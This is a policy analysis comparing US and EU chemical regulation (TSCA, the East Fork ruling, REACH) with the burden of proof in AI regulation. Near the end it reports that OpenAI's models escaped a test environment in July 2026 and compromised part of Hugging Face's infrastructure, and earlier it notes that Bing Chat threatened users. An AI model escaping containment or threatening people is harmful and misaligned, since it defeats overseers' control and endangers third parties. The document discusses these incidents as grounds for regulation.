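According to Bergeson (2026) in *The East Fork Decision*, the court also found that EPA had not used the best available science. Congress added that requirement in 2016, so the reform that removed one obstacle for EPA also gave companies a new ground for challenging its rules. Bergeson, whose firm advises chemical companies, also concludes from the ruling that EPA needs a robust reason to discount any information in its record.

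In 1991 the same court had accepted that asbestos was dangerous and had objected mainly to EPA's choice of remedy. In *East Fork* the problems began with the finding of risk itself. The reform was supposed to have made that finding simpler by excluding costs from it. EPA must now establish the risk again, use by use, before it can restrict anything.

In both rulings, the judges expected EPA to take workplace protections into account. In 1991 they told it to assume reasonable enforcement of workplace rules, and in 2026 they faulted it for giving protective equipment no credit. "To the extent necessary" may also limit EPA in some of the ways the repealed "least burdensome" requirement did, since a company can argue that a ban is unnecessary wherever an exposure limit would be enough. The new wording still requires less of EPA, which does not have to estimate the cost of every less restrictive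 option or show that a ban is worth its cost.

EPA could probably justify restrictions on most uses of methylene chloride again, since in 2020 it found 47 of them unreasonably risky even with a more generous assumption about protective equipment. The strict exposure limits will be harder to restore. EPA chose methylene chloride as one of the first ten chemicals to evaluate in December 2016, and almost ten years later the 2024 restrictions no longer apply.

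### The asbestos ban that survived

EPA's other early rule, issued in March 2024, banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. Most of the bans take effect within two years, including one on replacement car brakes. EPA had also banned those brakes in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit struck down that ban.

Some users have much longer. Chlor-alkali plants, which make chlorine and caustic soda using asbestos filters, have at least five years to convert, and a company with three plants has up to 12 years for the last one. The Department of Energy can use asbestos gaskets until 2037 at its Savannah River Site, where it disposes of nuclear material. During these periods, employers must keep exposure below a new workplace limit. The rule does not cover asbestos already in buildings. EPA is working on that separately, according to ADAO's *MAJOR INDUSTRY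 PETITIONERS WITHDRAW KEY SCIENTIFIC CHALLENGE IN ASBESTOS LITIGATION* (2026).

Chemical trade associations argued that the temporary protections showed the ban went further than necessary, because a workplace limit that controls the risk for 12 years can do so permanently. This is a good argument for a large plant that measures its air and keeps its equipment sealed. It is much weaker for brake repair, which thousands of small garages do with little supervision. Even for a large plant, EPA could reasonably accept some remaining risk during a conversion that it would not accept permanently.

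The United Steelworkers union wanted interim protection for more workers, and health groups wanted EPA to ban more types and uses of asbestos. A lottery had sent these challenges to the Fifth Circuit too. In May 2026 the trade associations dropped part of their case and told the court that they did not want it to vacate EPA's risk evaluation (American Chemistry Council, *2026 ACC WITHDRAWAL OF ISSUES*, 2026). At the hearing, government lawyer Laura Glickman argued that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ban any chemical, according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (ADAO, 2026), one of the challengers.

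In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, decided on November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge without deciding the merits because no challenger had properly shown standing. A challenger must show that a rule injures it and that a court can remedy the injury, and an association must show this for at least one of its members. The trade associations had addressed standing in their opening brief with one sentence and a quotation from an earlier case. EPA had not raised the issue, but the judges raised it themselves a few days before the hearing.

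The asbestos rule therefore remains in force without a decision on whether it is lawful. If the judges had reached that question, *East Fork* would have seriously threatened the rule, because the challengers had raised similar objections about whole-chemical findings and protective equipment. The panel expressly declined to discuss what *East Fork* means for other rules.

In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit pushed EPA the other way, finding its 2024 rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, too narrow. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend* (2026) explains that EPA had not adequately addressed exposure from waste, recycling, wastewater and sewage sludge. The rule stays in force while EPA reconsiders it.

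EPA is also loosening some of the rules itself. Bloomberg Law's *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (2025) reported that the Fifth Circuit paused a challenge to the perchloroethylene rule while the agency reconsidered parts of it, including its exposure limit of 0.14 ppm. Borst's *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals* (2026) reported that in July 2026 EPA gave companies more time to install air monitoring and safety equipment for two chemicals.

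### Rewriting the procedures and the law

EPA has also changed its general procedures for risk evaluations with each change of administration. The 2017 version left room for either one finding for the whole chemical or separate findings for each use, and the Ninth Circuit declined to choose between them. The 2024 version required EPA to examine every use and route of exposure, make one finding for the whole chemical, and generally disregard protective equipment. In 2025 EPA proposed to reverse all three, which would let it leave out uses and exposures it considered unlikely to matter, judge each remaining use separately, and take protective equipment into account. As of early April 2026, it planned to issue the final version that month.

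Industry groups supported the proposal because it would let EPA focus on the most dangerous uses and meet its deadlines. The US Chamber of Commerce added that TSCA should fill gaps left by other laws instead of duplicating them. Environmental groups called the proposal "legally baseless", and 15 state attorneys general predicted that it would make EPA underestimate serious risks. Activists in the "Make America Healthy Again" movement, usually allied with Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., also campaigned against it.

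Industry is right that reviewing every minor use takes time that EPA does not have. But to skip minor uses, EPA would have to decide which uses are minor before studying them, and several minor exposures can add up to a serious one. Because of *East Fork*, a future administration that returned to whole-chemical findings would probably lose in the Fifth Circuit.

Republicans in Congress want to change the statute as well. A House committee released a draft bill in January 2026, and a Senate committee released another in February. Both committees had held hearings by early March, but neither draft had become law by early April. The Senate draft mainly aims to speed up reviews of new chemicals.

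The House draft would set a higher threshold for evaluating existing chemicals. EPA would have to leave out of its evaluations any hazard or exposure that was not "more likely than not" to create an unreasonable risk. Latham & Watkins reads this as excluding any with less than a 50 percent chance of doing so, and notes that narrowing the evaluations could speed them up. EPA would also need a written justification before adding together exposures from different sources.

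If EPA applied the test to each exposure separately, it could exclude most of the danger from its evaluation. Suppose a chemical reaches people in five independent ways, each with a 40 percent chance of presenting an unreasonable risk. EPA would have to ignore all five, although the chance that at least one presents such a risk is 92 percent. The test would also be hardest to meet for chemicals with little data, because EPA would need to know the probable result of evaluating a hazard before it could include that hazard in an evaluation.

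## Who must prove AI systems safe: the use and limits of the chemicals precedent

People who want to regulate AI must make decisions about a product before anyone has good data on its harms, as EPA often had to with chemicals. Several writers have compared AI with hazardous chemicals for this reason. Very few mention TSCA, and the 1991 asbestos ruling seems to have played no part in the debate. Proposals to make developers prove their systems safe are more often modeled on the regulation of drugs or aircraft.

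### AI as a hazardous substance

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, a 2026 essay, makes the fullest comparison. "Forever chemicals" is the popular name for PFAS, the family that includes PFOA and PFOS. According to the essay, toxicologists at DuPont linked low doses to enlarged livers in rats around 1961. The company suppressed the evidence, and the chemicals spread into packaging, water and people's blood. AI might do harm in the same gradual way. A hiring system that always ranks certain candidates a little lower can do as much damage as one that visibly rejects a candidate outright, but without anyone noticing.

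The essay mentions TSCA once, in passing, and its lessons are mostly about measurement. In 1983 a National Academy of Sciences committee urged federal agencies to separate the question of how large a risk is from the question of what to do about it. Congress did something similar in 2016 when it told EPA to leave costs out of its risk findings. The disputes then moved to the assumptions behind those findings, such as whether workers wear respirators. According to the essay, this fits a pattern that regulators have struggled with for decades, in which "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions".

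Tests of AI systems also depend on such assumptions. If a model gives out dangerous instructions in one attempt out of 100, a test that allows a single attempt will probably find nothing wrong. A person who makes 100 independent attempts, however, has a 63 percent chance of getting the instructions at least once. A developer who had to prove safety would have a reason to prefer the single-attempt test. Moving the burden of proof to developers would therefore achieve little if they could also choose how to meet it.

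Dodds's (2020) blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* comes closer to the question of burden. Dodds calls it a thought experiment and bases it on REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law. Companies would register AI systems for certain uses, such as facial recognition, and submit standard documents and the results of agreed tests. They would also share data and costs, which REACH encourages chemical companies to do to avoid repeating animal tests. Dodds concedes that sharing may not help if AI systems differ too much in the data they need.

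EPA has attracted interest as a model for AI regulation, though not because of TSCA. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched all US federal agencies for useful case studies and scored each agency on five measures, including the number of restrictions in its rules, the share of staff with doctorates and its fines against large companies. EPA came first, scoring almost twice as high as the second-placed Federal Reserve. Its highest-scoring regulation covered hazardous air pollutants, which EPA regulates under a different law. These measures cannot show whether the rules worked, but they suggest that EPA's weakness on existing chemicals had more to do with TSCA than with the agency.

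### What a proof of safety would be

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that the US government approve the most advanced AI models before release. It compares their developers to the drug companies of the 1930s, which tested their products before sale only if they chose to. In 1937 a company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a deadly solvent, and the disaster led Congress to pass a drug safety law the next year. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) would have developers present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before they begin development.

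Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. They write that the principle could "in theory" move the burden of proof to whoever wants to carry out a dangerous activity. They admit that this reading lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in a 2010 case about pulp mills.

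A treaty on the northeast Atlantic put the burden of proof on countries that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea. They had to report studies showing that the dumping would do no harm. Congress had earlier reversed the burden for PCBs in much the same way. In both cases, lawmakers already knew which hazard to name. It is much harder to name the hazards of an AI system whose abilities may surprise its developer.

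Critics of these proposals reply that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like, so a literal demand for one would ban AI development. Some arithmetic supports them. If a regulator wanted 95 percent confidence that a model causes a serious accident in fewer than one in a million uses, the developer would need about 3 million test runs without an accident. The result would hold only if real use resembled the tests. Even then, a model used a billion times a day could cause up to 1,000 serious accidents daily.

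Under a looser demand, developers might submit thousands of pages that only large companies can afford to produce, or prove some narrow property that has little to do with danger. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, cannot establish safety the way crash tests do for cars or clinical trials do for drugs.

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), give four reasons why approval on the drug model fits advanced AI poorly:

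- Regulators would struggle to define the product.
- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms.
- The risks may spread from one system or user to others.
- Many different parties build, adapt and deploy a system.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, so a regulator who approves one model has not examined the whole system that people use. A drug company, by contrast, submits a fixed compound for a stated use.

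These are strong objections to demanding certainty, but drug regulators do not demand it. They accept known risks when the benefits justify them. An AI regulator could set a limited standard, for example that a model must not enable a novice to make a particular weapon. The developer would then have to provide evidence only on that point, without proving that the model was safe in every respect.

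*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when a regulator can enforce such a standard without access to a model's internals. In the paper's scheme, a company pays a fee to enter the market and receives a license whose value depends on how its model performs on test data. A company that knows its model falls short expects to lose money and stays out, so the regulator does not have to prove a violation.

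The scheme can exclude every bad provider and keep every good one only if any random mixture of failing models also fails. (A further technical condition is that the set of failing results must be closed.) For example, a rule might require a medical model to be more than 80 percent accurate for both men and women. One model scores 95 percent for men and 70 percent for women, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A company that sends each request to one of the two at random scores 82.5 percent for both groups and passes without improving either model.

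Checklists often have this weakness because a model can fail in many different ways, and a mixture can average those failures out. The regulator can fix this by tightening the rule, but then some good providers also fail. Singh and colleagues also assume that companies know how their models perform and that tests can measure the relevant property. Both assumptions are reasonable for accuracy but doubtful for the catastrophic risks that concern Druzin and colleagues.

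### Waiting for evidence, or requiring it

The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, argues that governments should regulate only to correct a demonstrated market failure, and only when the benefits exceed the costs. It also appeals to the "option value" of information, meaning that a government can make a better choice if it waits until it knows more.

That argument depends on the information arriving during the wait. For chemicals it often did not, and in 1998 many of the highest-volume ones still had no public data on basic toxicity. AI researchers publish far more than chemical companies did, and problems can surface within days of a release. But developers hold much of the best evidence and choose what to publish.

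*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes this selective disclosure central to its case against waiting. It notes that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023 and that Microsoft never published a report explaining why. It also notes that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls but does not refute them, and the paper acknowledges that the people who make them about AI are a diverse group.

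Casper and colleagues' main argument is that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone rules on what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing a certain type of model, but is a reason to adopt rules on how developers work. Rules of the second kind, such as a duty to register a model or report accidents, produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including risk assessments by outsiders, monitoring after release and protection for whistleblowers.

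A duty to assess risks would apply to every model above a certain cost or amount of computing power, whether or not anyone suspected danger. This would avoid the circular problem in TSCA's testing rules, under which EPA needed evidence of risk or exposure before it could order a company to produce that evidence. A developer can estimate how much computing power a model will use before training begins, so it would know by then whether the duty applied.

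Compulsory records would also change a company's incentives. Under TSCA, companies had a reason not to look for risks. Casper and colleagues find a similar incentive in lawyers' usual warning to employees that an email about a dangerous design may later help someone sue the company. If every developer had to assess its risks in writing, and courts could compare its records with those of its competitors, a company would gain less by not looking.

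Casper and colleagues answer the objection about cost by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to carry out even the more demanding measures, such as risk assessments. This answer works well for the largest developers but less well for a small company that crosses the threshold. They do not deny that the information might lead to stricter rules later, but reply that it would do so only by persuading policymakers.

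### What happened when Europe reversed the burden

REACH is a practical test of requiring companies to supply data. Under its principle of "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports a substance in more than small amounts must register it and supply information on its properties and safe use. Unlike TSCA, REACH applied this requirement to chemicals already on sale, in stages that ended in 2018.

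REACH produced much more information than TSCA, but the quality was disappointing. According to the European Commission's *Chemicals* (2019), companies had registered more than 22,000 substances, but a third of the registration files did not fully meet the information requirements. By comparison, EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 existing chemicals by 2005. The figures are not fully comparable, since companies can register a substance under REACH using older data or other sources instead of new tests.

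By the end of 2017, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) had checked 1,952 of 42,393 files for compliance, or 4.6 percent, according to its own figures. For substances made in the smallest amounts, it had checked only 1.5 percent. Of all the files it checked, 1,342, or 69 percent, led to a draft decision against the company. The agency probably chose files that looked weak, which would explain why this share is so much higher than a third.

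At that rate a company has little reason to do the work properly. If a good file costs €1 million more than a poor one and regulators check 5 percent of files, the penalty for a poor file must exceed €20 million to make cheating unprofitable. At 20 percent, the minimum that the Commission proposed in 2019, that threshold falls to €5 million. If a failed check only leads to an order to supply the missing data, a company that submits a poor file has at worst delayed spending the €1 million.

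*No data, no market* (2023), by the environmental law group ClientEarth, concluded that the principle had remained a slogan, partly because the requirements were too vague and left out some substances. ECHA's *Five years on* (2026) reported that files had improved between 2021 and 2025 but that many substances still awaited full evaluation. REACH moved the work of producing data to companies, but regulators still had to read the data and decide what to do.

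Because only a few companies make the most advanced models, an AI regulator could examine every file instead of one in twenty. But each file would be much harder to judge, since chemists have agreed on tests for basic toxicity, while AI researchers have no comparable tests for most of the dangers in dispute.

### The burdens in current AI law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts heavier duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". As the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, the law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer who disagrees has to make the case that its model lacks them. The Commission can also add models below this threshold to the category, which matters because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities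 from less computing power.

By Casper and colleagues' count in February 2025, the EU AI Act fully included nine of their 15 proposed measures and partly included five more. The United States had adopted one, a government institute to study AI safety.

The Act moves the burden of producing data to developers, but not the other two burdens:

| | TSCA in 1976, existing chemicals | REACH | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
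|---|---|---|---|
| Who must produce the data | Companies, after EPA justifies each request | Companies | Developers |
| Who must justify a restriction | EPA | Public authorities, for most substances | The Commission |
| If nobody acts | The chemical stays on sale | An unregistered substance cannot be sold | The model can be sold |

A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. If its risk assessment is poor and nobody at the Commission notices, the model goes on sale, as a chemical would have under TSCA. But the Commission starts with a file on the model, whereas EPA often started with no information about a chemical.

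The EU's AI Act also treats some older products more leniently. As adopted, it gave developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 two more years to comply, whereas TSCA's exemption from review had no end date. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, are closer to TSCA's exemption. They generally apply to a system that was already on the market when they took effect only if its maker later changes the design significantly, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply. A company may therefore keep an old design to avoid the rules, much as TSCA favored old chemicals over safer substitutes.

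The September 2026 accord between the US government and AI companies is voluntary. It may lead companies to produce more evidence, but it does not legally require them to, and it does not keep a model off the market if they don't.

### Where AI differs from chemicals

Asbestos is the same today as in 1976, so a good study of it stays useful for decades. Developers replace AI models often, and as the essay on forever chemicals acknowledges, even a small change can affect a model's safety. Grandfathering is less dangerous for AI models than for chemicals because most exempt models will soon be obsolete. But safety evidence also goes out of date quickly. If a test took five to seven and a half years to order and complete, as under TSCA, hardly anyone would still be using the model by the time the results arrived.

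Lawmakers must therefore decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have counted a modified version of a large model as new if the modification used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This test was clear, but cost is a poor guide to danger because a cheap modification can remove a model's safeguards.

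AI can also do harm before anyone sells it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI reported this publicly and to European regulators. A rule like "no data, no market" would not have prevented the incident, because such a rule applies only when a product reaches the market. To cover such cases, a law would have to impose duties during development, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* proposes.

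Free speech is a further complication, at least in the United States. Restricting a chemical such as methylene chloride does not limit speech, but AI models produce text and images, and courts may treat some limits on them as limits on speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that an approval system could survive a challenge because its procedures would give developers enough protection. The burden of proof may be the hardest part to defend. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case on film licensing, the Supreme Court held that the censor must prove a film unprotected. A rule that made developers prove that the opinions in their models' output are harmless would probably fail for that reason. A rule about whether a model can break into computer systems would have a better chance, because it concerns the model's capabilities rather than the opinions in its output.
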